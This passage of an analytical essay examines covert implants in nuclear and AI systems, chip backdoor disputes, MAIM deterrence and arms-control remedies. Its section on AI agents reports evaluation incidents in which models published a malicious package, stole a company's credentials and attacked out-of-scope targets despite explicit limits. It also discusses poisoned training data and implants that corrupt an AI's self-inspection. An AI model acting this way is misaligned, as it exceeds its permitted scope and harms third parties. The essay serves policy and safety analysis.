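After a three-week crisis, 94% of them remain. A bad software package that the target can replace everywhere in two days would be gone long before the crisis ended.

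The attacker could therefore prove that the chips have a flaw, perhaps by stopping a few of them at an announced time, and still keep nearly all of its advantage. In the earlier bargaining example, that led to a settlement on the attacker's terms. A permanent flaw in silicon is better suited to coercion than a compromised software package. It is also less likely to cause a war through the target's false confidence, provided that the attacker reveals it.

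Even if a flaw in a chip is permanent, the attacker may not be able to use it forever. If the implant needs a signal over the network, the target can disconnect the data centre in an afternoon. Disconnecting it wouldn't stop an implant triggered by a date or by something in the chip's workload. The target could also move its most important work to chips from another maker, or change its software to avoid the flaw.

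Meltdown and Spectre, two accidental flaws in processors, give some idea of how long a software workaround takes. Researchers told chip makers about them in mid-2017, and the public learned of them in January 2018, so software companies had about seven months to prepare in secret. Nobody could repair the processors already in use, but the companies wrote patches that blocked much of the danger, though some slowed computers down. A target that learned of a flaw in its AI chips at the start of a crisis would have far less time, and might get little help from their maker.

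An attacker that revealed a flaw would also lose future sales. In May 2023, China ruled that the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed a security review. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from it, and other Chinese companies became very cautious (Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, 2025). The reaction to a proven backdoor would presumably be worse and spread to other countries. A state that hopes to sell its rival the next generation of chips might therefore keep even a permanent flaw secret.

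### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China and made it weak enough to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", according to The Independent's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*.

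In a statement that Geopolitechs translated, the regulator claimed that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems. It mentioned that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. This was a claim about what Nvidia could build. The statement did not identify an altered part of the H20 or describe a test that had found one.

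Nvidia denied the accusation that day and again in a blog post the following week. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that Nvidia's chips don't contain any of these and never should. A company with a backdoor to hide would say the same, so the denial alone should hardly have changed the regulator's estimate of how likely a backdoor was. Nvidia also can't rule out changes it doesn't know about, such as one made by a disloyal employee or a manufacturer.

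An account linked to Chinese state television then claimed that hardware backdoors could let someone shut down Nvidia's H20 chip remotely, according to the Vietnamese report *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc* (dientuungdung.vn). By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the chip. *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that they discouraged it most strongly for government and national security work.

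In January 2026, China also restricted imports of the more powerful H200. Observers quoted by BGR suggested several motives, including security, support for Chinese chipmakers and bargaining over trade. That November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, while the US government was investigating its compliance with export rules.

None of these accounts contains technical evidence of a backdoor. That isn't conclusive, because a government that finds a real implant may keep quiet so that the attacker keeps relying on it. But China made its accusation publicly, and proof would have embarrassed the US government and damaged Nvidia around the world. Since China also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases, it most likely had suspicions but no proof.

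The dispute is a counterexample to Gartzke and Lindsay's expectation that targets underestimate their exposure. China was buying chips from its main rival and assumed they were compromised, or at least acted as if they were. It also had time to keep the chips out of its most sensitive work without first finding anything wrong with them.

China would have fewer options in a crisis. An analyst quoted by BGR estimated that about 60% of China's leading AI models depended on Nvidia hardware. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, the analyst Chen Jing said existing H20s and H200s could sustain companies' current operations for another six to twelve months. Training the next generation of models would be harder, because it requires thousands of chips to work together reliably for months. If the chips contained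 an implant and a crisis began suddenly, much of China's AI industry would still be running on them.

### Location checks and remote shutdown

The Chip Security Act, the American proposal that worried the Chinese regulator, is a bill that Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced in May 2025 to prevent the smuggling of advanced chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a later version, in which a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require such a mechanism for exported chips.

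The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that this version doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, but Congress still had to pass the package.

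The most demanding option under discussion is a location check by "ping". A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes $t$ seconds, the distance $d$ in kilometres is at most

$$d \le \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2}$$

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away but not closer. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is in roughly the right region, as long as the reply comes from that chip.

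The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account and adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

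Nvidia has also developed software that can estimate where its chips are. The company describes it as a tool customers install to monitor the health and inventory of their chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

A declared control is much less likely than a secret one to cause a war by surprise. If both governments know that one of them can turn off some of the other's chips, both can account for that when they estimate how a conflict would go. The buyer can also keep its military systems on other hardware, or refuse to buy. The seller's government could threaten a shutdown without having to prove the control exists. It could probably carry out the threat only once before buyers went elsewhere, much as Japan and others did after China cut off rare-earth exports in 2010.

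A control can still be dangerous when the buyer has been told about it. In a crisis, a remote shutdown could pressure the buyer to use its systems before they are disabled, and someone else might learn to operate it. NVIDIA cites as an example the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that openly included government access. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and the built-in access undermined users' trust.

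The buyer would also struggle to confirm that the declared control was the only one. A channel that carries location checks might also carry a shutdown command. Acton raised the same problem about spying code. Even a location check with no hidden function would show a rival roughly where the data centres were.

NVIDIA accepts optional software that the user controls but rejects a shutdown mechanism wired into the chip. Optional software would reassure an honest buyer, who could inspect it or turn it off. But a smuggler could also turn it off, which would defeat the purpose of the bill. Features that make a control hard for smugglers to remove also make it hard for a worried government to confirm that the control does nothing else.

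### AI agents that attacked software suppliers

In 2026, AI agents carried out supply-chain attacks of their own. Some of the known cases were accidents during tests, and others happened only in simulations. None was an implant that a government had planned and was holding in reserve.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anthropic had given the model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's defences removed it.

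One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. The company learned of the intrusion only after Anthropic reviewed its records. PyPI had removed the package within about an hour, but this did not revoke the credentials the model had already taken.

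Early in the run, the model recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then convinced itself that everything was simulated. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own, but said its behaviour fell short of ideal whatever it believed about its surroundings.

The incident was rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real organisations, only one of which involved a malicious package. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a higher rate in a single test, run 122 times with several models. The agents, which AISI had deliberately given internet access, took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. In one case, an agent tried and failed to compromise a real open-source project, as the software developer Willison discusses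 on his blog.

On 28 September, AISI published results from simulations that put no live systems at risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never carried out an unauthorised attack of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. The fake targets were outside the scope of the task. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

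Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such activity, so the percentages don't show how often the public version would do this. The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of the results. AISI still thinks the model could attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

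These agents acted immediately to complete a task. An implant for a future crisis has to stay hidden for months or years, and the tests didn't measure whether an agent could keep one hidden that long. They did show that agents can carry out an attack that once needed skilled people, which could make it cheaper for a state to keep trying new suppliers after it loses an implant.

Accidental attacks could also be mistaken for deliberate ones. Anthropic's earliest incidents occurred in April, and it notified the first victims in late July. If a government had found during those months that an American company's AI model had broken into a military supplier, it might well have blamed the US government.

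## How the danger differs when the rivals are AI systems

An AI system could be a party to a conflict, with running copies of the model as its forces. States could also come into conflict over which of them builds the most powerful AI. A search turned up no published work that applies Gartzke and Lindsay's argument directly to either situation, so the applications below are inferences from their work and related research.

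### One flaw in every copy

Suppose a party has ten forces, and an attacker can disable each of them with 90% probability. If the ten attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten forces fail is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If the forces are copies of one model and the attack relies on a flaw they share, it disables either all of them or none, so the chance that all ten fail is 90%.

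On average, one force in ten survives whether the forces are independent or identical copies. Which is better depends on how many the party needs. If a single survivor can do unacceptable damage, as with nuclear missiles, independent forces are much better, because at least one survives 65% of the time, compared with 10% for identical copies. A party that needs at least half its forces would do better with identical copies, because it would keep all ten 10% of the time, whereas five or more independent forces would survive less than 0.2% of the time.

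An attacker can more easily be confident of success when its targets share a flaw. In the earlier example, an attacker facing a determined target had to be about 95% sure that its implant would work. Against ten identical copies, it needs to be that sure of only one flaw, whereas against ten independent forces it would have to be about 99.5% sure of each implant.

The attacker may also be able to test its implant beforehand. Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that a disarming attack on a nuclear power is a one-off event in which an enormous number of things must go right, and which nobody can test in advance. But a model's weights are a file, and an attacker that steals them can rehearse on an exact copy of the target's model, though not on the hardware, communications and people around it.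 Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

Having many copies also helps the target, because an accident in one can reveal the flaw in all of them. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of setting off the implant by mistake, the chance of exposure in a given year is about 0.1% with ten copies and about 63% with ten thousand.

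Once the target knows about the flaw, it may recover very quickly. Replacing a part in every missile can take weeks, but sending a one-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 minutes. The attacker would then have to destroy the backups or the hardware before the target restored its copies.

Restoring an earlier version of an AI system removes an implant only if that version is clean. If the attacker poisoned the training data fourteen months ago, every version saved since then may contain the implant, and restoring an older one means losing more than a year of training. If the target doesn't know when the poisoning happened, it can't tell which versions are safe.

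Quick recovery also lowers the costs of fighting. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that a conflict people would find costly might not be costly to the AI systems fighting it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people can.) In the earlier bargaining example, with costs of 0.2 each, the two sides' estimates had to differ by more than 0.4 to rule out a deal. If restoring copies cut the costs to 0.05 each, any difference above 0.1 would rule one out. An implant that raised the attacker's estimate of its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65 would then prevent a deal, though it wouldn't have at the original costs.

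### When the system inspects itself

A state that suspects an implant in its missiles can ask engineers who had no part in building them to check. An AI system might instead use copies of its own model to inspect its forces. An implant that disables the forces could then disable the inspection too, for instance by keeping the copies from recognising signs of tampering.

The earlier inspection example assumed a 10% chance of an implant, a 90% detection rate and a 5% rate of false alarms. Now let $k$ be the chance that an implant also disables the inspection, so that the result always comes back clean. After a clean result, the chance of an implant is

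$$\frac{0.01 + 0.09k}{0.865 + 0.09k}$$

If $k$ is zero, this is 1.2%, as before. If $k$ is 0.5, it is 6%. If $k$ is 1, it is about 10.5%, slightly higher than before the inspection, because clean systems sometimes raise false alarms and compromised ones never do.

If $k$ is above about 0.16, even a clean result leaves the chance above 2.8%, the threshold at which the target in the crisis example should back down. A target that overlooked this possibility would stand firm when it should back down.

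Having more copies of an AI system inspect for implants doesn't help if they all have the same blind spot. Ten independent inspections that each caught half of all implants would together miss about one in a thousand, but ten identical copies could still miss half.

A well-designed AI system might recognize that tampering could also have corrupted its self-inspection, and so give a clean result little weight. It would avoid false confidence but be left with its earlier estimate, which the attacker may also have influenced. A model trained to dismiss evidence of tampering would keep trusting its forces even if the inspection raised an alarm. Gartzke and Lindsay's expectation that targets underestimate their exposure is therefore more plausible for a system that has to judge its own reliability than for a state with outside inspectors.

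### Could AI systems make promises that states can't?

Clifton defines costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for every agent than some other possible outcome. He asks why intelligent, rational agents would ever reach such an outcome, as Fearon asked about war. With implants, part of the reason is that the target can't credibly promise to leave the implant alone. But two AI agents might be able to read the programs that determine each other's actions, and a promise written into such a program could be more believable than a government's word.

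Game theorists study this possibility with "commitment games", in which agents make binding commitments before they act. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to show why the kind of commitment matters. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. A one-sided promise to cooperate doesn't help, since the other player would still gain by betrayal. A conditional promise can help, because each player could commit to cooperating only if the other has made a matching commitment.

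Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended this idea to secrets in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. There, an agent can commit to disclosing private information provided the other agent has committed to an acceptable response. They prove that, under certain conditions, such agents can avoid outcomes that both would regret.

An agreement about implants might work as follows:

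1. The target's program commits to leaving in place any implant the attacker reveals, and to accepting an agreed settlement.
2. The attacker's program checks this commitment and then reveals the implant.
3. The target verifies that the implant works, and the two sides settle.

In the earlier bargaining example, the hidden implant led to a war worth 0.75 to the attacker and −0.15 to the target. With this agreement, they could settle on 0.85 for the attacker and 0.15 for the target, which is better for both.

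The target would also have a reason to sign the agreement before it knew whether there was an implant. If 10% of rivals have one and the target splits the stake equally with the others, its expected share is 0.435 without the agreement and 0.465 with it.

But the agreement makes implants more valuable. An attacker without one gets 0.5. Having one was worth an extra 0.25 before the agreement and is now worth an extra 0.35, so more rivals may decide to plant them. If the proportion of rivals with an implant rises from 10% to more than about 19%, the target would have done better without the agreement.

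Some rivals wouldn't want reliable disclosure to exist. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations in which one party can prove what it knows to another but would often prefer to withhold it. It finds that being able to disclose evidence can leave that party worse off in some equilibria. A rival without an implant might be in this position. While nobody can prove anything, the target may suspect that this rival has an implant and act more carefully. Once attackers with implants can safely prove that they have them, the target can infer that a rival offering no proof probably has no implant.

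The methods for making these promises could also create new weaknesses. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that DiGiovanni and Clifton's approach requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical. It would also be dangerous between military rivals, since the code might reveal flaws that the other side didn't know about. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on its weights, and a rival that had the weights could use them to rehearse attacks on the agent. Yet the rival might not be able to tell from the weights whether the agent would keep its promise. A short conventional program that controlled all changes to the forces would be easier to check, but the rival would have to be sure that the program really controlled those changes and that the target had no other forces.

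A worse problem is that the attacker has already compromised the target. If the implant can also alter the program the target uses to verify the attacker's claims, the attacker could pass off a weak implant as a strong one, or get the target to accept proof of an implant that doesn't exist. The target would then make a major concession to a bluffer. If the target recognises this risk, it can't fully trust any proof its own machines have checked, so it still has reason to doubt the attacker's claims. Verifiable promises could therefore solve the commitment problem only if the two sides had some equipment they could both trust, and implants are a reason to doubt that they would.

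### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States are more likely than AI systems to face these problems first. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that if one state were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would expect to be dominated and would sabotage the project first. Each state would know this and hold back, a situation they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

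In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja name fully autonomous AI research, or "intelligence recursion", as an activity that would clearly justify sabotage. A state with many AI systems designing their own successors might quickly turn a small lead into a huge one, or lose control of the result. The response could escalate in stages. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions cyberattacks and model poisoning and, in more extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

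The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project rather than to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say MAIM needs neither a secure second strike nor proof of who carried out the sabotage, since expecting its project to fail may be enough to make a state hold back.

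Fearon doubts that the stakes would be so high. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even superintelligence probably couldn't reliably protect a state from nuclear retaliation. Its rivals could disconnect their command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or deliver their weapons in other ways. If both sides had advanced AI, the defender could also use it to find and fix the flaws that the attacker hoped to exploit. If he is right, falling behind in AI would be much less dangerous for a nuclear power than MAIM's proponents assume.

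Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how fast AI actually progresses. A leader who wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralise their country's nuclear weapons could still order a preventive attack.

### Can hidden access deter?

A simple model helps to show what MAIM would require. Let $W$ be the value of winning the race, $K$ the cost of trying, and $s$ the chance that sabotage stops the project. If giving up is worth nothing, a state should race when

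$$(1-s)\,W > K$$

If $W$ is 100 and $K$ is 5, sabotage has to be more than 95% likely to work before the state gives up. If $K$ is 40, the threshold is 60%. A state that expects to lose to its rival if it stops would need an even stronger deterrent. MAIM therefore depends on restraint by both sides, and *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as including limits on a state's own AI development.

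*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little extra reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protection, which raises $K$ in the model. The threat could also steer it away from the riskiest methods. These are real benefits, but they would not prevent the race.

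Deterrence depends on the racing state's own estimate of $s$. Suppose a rival's implants in the racing state's data centres are 96% likely to stop the project, but the racing state puts the chance at 20%. It will race and probably lose the project. The implants can prevent superintelligence, but they don't deter the racing state, and the two states end up in a crisis that both might have avoided if the racing state had known the true chance. This is the problem Gartzke and Lindsay describe, applied to data centres instead of missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that MAIM would work only if key decision-makers already believed in it.

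MAIM doesn't rely entirely on secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that data centres for advanced AI are very large and give off so much heat that states can't easily put them underground. Everyone knows that a missile could hit one, and revealing that threat doesn't weaken it. States could also openly threaten to block the supply of chips.

But open attacks have serious problems too. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Covert attacks would be less provocative, but *Against racing to AGI* notes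 that even leading states have found it hard to do severe, targeted damage through hacking.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat can deter without being precise. They note that American generals have suggested the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack, and that no rival seems eager to find out how severe an attack would have to be. The comparison only partly fits hidden access, because rivals know the United States has nuclear weapons, even if they may be unsure when it would use them. With an implant, they are also unsure whether the other side can carry out the threat.

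One suggestion is that early sabotage could serve as a warning if other communication fails. This might show that the attacker is capable, but it would also use up some of the attacker's access. A state with four independent ways into a rival's AI project, each with an even chance of working, has about a 94% chance that at least one will work. If it uses two as warnings and the rival closes both, that chance falls to 75%.

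To preserve the threat, "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, calls for states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This requires a promise that Gartzke and Lindsay think the target can't credibly make. Satellites could show whether a state had moved its data centres underground, but it would be much harder to check whether the state had quietly removed an implant or fixed the flaw that let a rival in. The argument for MAIM is therefore stronger for visible physical vulnerabilities than for hidden digital ones.

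### The critics and the replies

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and doubt that MAIM meets them. The table lists their objections alongside points from Hendrycks and Khoja, some of which were replies to other critics.

| Condition | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line that triggers a response | AI improves gradually, so no single step stands out | Fully automated AI research is a clear line, and vaguer ones can also deter |
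| Enough warning | A state could hide a project, or its rivals could misjudge it | Automated research would probably need months or years to produce superintelligence |
| Knowing who attacked | AI could make attacks very hard to trace | MAIM doesn't depend on attribution |
| A force that survives attack | Nobody knows what would survive an advanced AI attack | MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation |
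| A response that works | States can rebuild data centres or move the training elsewhere | Current projects are easy to disrupt, and protecting them would slow them down |
| A weapon that stays under control | AI could escape its owner's control | That danger gives even allies a reason to worry about the project |
| Mutual understanding | States don't yet accept MAIM | Norms will change as security officials grasp the stakes |

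The replies about retaliation and attribution seem right as far as stopping a project goes. But attribution would still matter afterwards, because the victim might retaliate against the wrong country.

Getting warning of a rival's progress is harder. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that a state could monitor its rival's chips and data centres and still miss a breakthrough in algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had built for much less than American companies were spending. Research would be even harder to follow if it were spread across many laboratories.

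A state could also mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival starts automated AI research, and that monitoring catches 90% of real cases but gives a false alarm in 5% of other years. About 73% of alarms would then be false. A state that sabotaged its rival after every alarm would usually be attacking a harmless project. If each side expected the other to do this, either might attack first.

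Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair reply to the claim that MAIM created the problem. They propose inspections and regular talks to reduce the danger, but they concede that states would probably begin with espionage. A spy watching a rival's project could also steal its model, and the rival might see the spying as preparation for an attack, as in the nuclear case.

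Mazarr returned to the debate after their reply, and the search found no later reply from them. He argues that Cold War stability came from neither side being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM would have both sides constantly threatening to attack first on ambiguous evidence. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which a state would have to attack or be dominated. He prefers restraint and resilience.

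Some American experts want to deter the attacks that MAIM relies on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy with credible commitments to respond to the theft of model weights or attacks on AI infrastructure, for example with economic sanctions. The strategy would have a detailed, largely classified part to guide officials and a shorter, deliberately less specific public part to influence rivals. If China believed these threats, it would be less willing to sabotage an American project, and MAIM would restrain the United States less. But the editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues warn that covert attacks undermine deterrence by punishment, because the victim may not know whom to punish. A victim that hasn't found an implant also doesn't know that there is anything to punish.

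## Ways to reduce the danger and what each costs

In Gartzke and Lindsay's account, an implant leads to war only if a rival plants it, keeps it secret, and then confronts a target that still trusts its forces. Each main remedy would prevent one of these steps. The remedies require spending money or giving up intelligence or control over the weapons, and some would make a different kind of disaster more likely.

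### Promising to stay out of command systems

The most direct remedy is for nuclear powers not to plant implants. In 2014, Richard Danzig of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the United States, China and Russia commit not to attack each other's nuclear command systems. Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018) describes his plan and a later one by a writer named Malcolmson. Malcolmson thought that countries that truly trusted each other might also save much of the cost of modernising their nuclear defences.

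The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, held talks between American and Russian experts from 2019 to 2021. *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), which came out of those talks, also proposes putting missiles, warning systems and their suppliers off limits. It would rule out spying as well as sabotage, because a target can mistake one for the other. NTI thinks neither country would lose much, since the information from such spying would probably not be decisive.

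Acton's work suggests that giving up access to a rival's systems has a more serious drawback, because a state might then have less warning of a real attack and less evidence that an alarm was false. Each state wants to know at all times whether its rival is preparing to launch, and Acton notes that hacking may allow continuous monitoring, which no practical number of satellites in low orbit could provide.

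A ban would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they could confirm that a command network contains no implant only by searching it, which its owner would never allow. NTI concedes that reliable verification may be "very difficult, or even impossible". In 2019, Lindsay called cyber arms control proposals "inherently incredible", because they ask the parties to promise not to lie, and a party that intended to lie would make the same promise.

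Supporters think an unverified promise is still worth having. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification provisions but still limits what its members can openly endorse. CSIS argues that a declared policy of restraint might calm rivals even without verification. Restraint would also deny them malware they could copy and use against its makers. But the Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

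A ban that one side secretly breaks could increase the false confidence that Gartzke and Lindsay worry about. In the earlier crisis example, a target that put the chance of an implant at 10% backed down. Suppose a ban cuts the true share of rivals with implants from 10% to 5%, but convinces the target that the share is only 1%. The target then stands firm, and the number of crises in which neither side backs down rises from zero to about 69 in 1,000. A ban helps most when targets already trust their forces too much. If the target had believed the 1% figure before the ban, the ban would have lowered the number from 118 to 69.

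Political conditions for an agreement are poor. American and Russian officials discussed cyber risks to nuclear forces in September 2021, according to the Deep Cuts Commission, but Russia invaded Ukraine five months later. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Joint Statement from High-Ranking Former Officials and Nuclear Experts Across the Globe*, 2026). *Attacking the Brain* (Iore, 2025) calls for a treaty to protect command systems, and an article in Russia in Global Affairs argues for a moratorium on cyberattacks against nuclear systems. *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct for Nuclear Command* (Crawford, 2026) describes a treaty on command systems as unlikely and proposes a non-binding code of 15 rules instead. A state could also make a pledge on its own without negotiating,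 but the pledge would be just as hard to verify.

### Deciding before a crisis

Lindsay accepts that a government might reasonably want a way to limit the damage if deterrence fails. In his 2020 article, he asks only that leaders deliberately weigh this benefit against the added risk that deterrence will fail. Under NTI's proposal, whoever has the authority to order nuclear use would have to approve any operation that could disrupt another country's deterrent.

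A simple calculation shows what the leaders would need to ask. Suppose an implant would prevent a share $e$ of the losses in a nuclear war, but would multiply the chance of such a war by $m$. It lowers the expected losses only if

$$m\,(1-e) < 1$$

An implant that halves the losses in a war is worth having only if it less than doubles the chance of war, and one that prevents 90% of the losses only if it raises that chance less than tenfold. This leaves out any advantage in disputes that don't end in war. The implant's designers can try to estimate how much it would reduce losses, but they are poorly placed to estimate how much it would raise the chance of war, because that depends on how the rival's leaders would behave in a crisis.

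Reviewing implants properly would require briefing more people on some of the government's most closely guarded secrets, any of whom could leak them. The review would also have to come before the first break-in, since discovering the spying that precedes an implant might be enough to alarm the rival. An implant can outlast the leader who approved it, so each new leader would need to review it again. Requiring high-level approval might also make discovery worse, because a target that knew about the rule could no longer dismiss an implant as the work of an overeager spy agency.

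When a target discovers an implant, NTI wants the two governments to use their cyber hotline within hours. This could prevent a mistaken accusation, but they would first have to agree on how much technical detail to share, and an intruder might lie. Even harmless cooperation has proved difficult. In 2000, the American and Russian presidents agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow for sharing data on missile launches. After more than a decade of effort it had not opened, because of disputes over taxes, legal liability and American missile defence.

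### Revealing a capability without explaining it

An attacker could announce that it has ways to disable nuclear forces without explaining them, which might make its rivals less confident. But the cyber commitment problem remains, because the rivals could dismiss the announcement as a bluff or search their systems and find the implant.

A warning from a third party avoids part of this problem. A group of former officials, retired officers and experts that NTI convened in 2016 said publicly that no nuclear state can assume its digital components are free of compromise. A government that believed this would be less likely to trust its missiles blindly, but it might also become more anxious about them and take some of the risky precautions described below.

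The target can disclose information too, and Lindsay advises states to advertise that their command systems have backups and can keep working during a cyberattack. Suppose an attacker is 95% sure that its implant will block a launch order, then learns of a separate radio link that has a 20% chance of getting the order through. Its confidence that the order will be blocked should fall to 76%, far below what it needed to fight a determined target in the earlier example.

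Lindsay calls this step politically difficult. Describing a backup also tells rivals what to attack next. A state could limit that risk by publicly demonstrating that its orders get through, without revealing the route they take. However, a state with an undiscovered implant might sincerely advertise a backup that doesn't work, and the attacker would know this and not be deterred.

### Changing the shape of the network

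Jacquelyn Schneider, lead author of the wargame study, argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the effect of a cyberattack depends on the structure of the network it hits. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors and command centres, and the links between them. A network with many small nodes and many routes between them can keep working after losing a lot of nodes, while one that depends on a few large hubs can collapse after losing one or two.

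She distinguishes three ways nuclear weapons might come to be used. Deliberate use is part of a state's strategy, such as a first strike on a rival whose command system it has disabled. Inadvertent use is the unplanned result of a conventional war, for instance when an attack on a military network makes the victim think it is about to lose its nuclear forces. Accidental use happens without any decision to use the weapons, perhaps because someone misunderstands an order or a safety device fails. Her table relates these to whether the network relies on hubs and whether nuclear and conventional forces share it.

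| | A few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| Separate from conventional forces | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

The danger depends on how sure an attacker can be of the result. If a network has a few hubs and serves only nuclear forces, the attacker knows what it is hitting and can expect the damage to spread. This combination best fits Gartzke and Lindsay's argument. If conventional forces use the same hubs, an enemy has a reason to attack them in an ordinary war. If the forces share many small nodes instead, each node is a less tempting target, but the network becomes so complicated that an attack can have unexpected effects.

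The table suggests a problem with NTI's proposal to separate nuclear from conventional command systems where possible. A state that separates them but keeps its few hubs reduces the risk of inadvertent use but increases the risk of deliberate attack. To get the full benefit, it would also have to build more nodes, and NTI acknowledges that complete separation alone would be expensive. The Pentagon plans to integrate the two kinds of system more closely, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

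Adding command centres also weakens control. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of disabling any one centre. If there are three, each with different software, its chance of disabling them all is about 86%. But if each centre has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of wrongly issuing a launch order, having three roughly triples that risk. Schneider recognises that states limit the number of command centres so that rogue officers or officials can't launch the weapons.

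Her cheaper alternative is to keep the hubs and defend them better. It is less safe, because a government can't easily prove that its defences will hold. The United States has begun to look for weaknesses. A 2022 law requires the defence secretary to review the safety of nuclear weapons and their command and warning systems.

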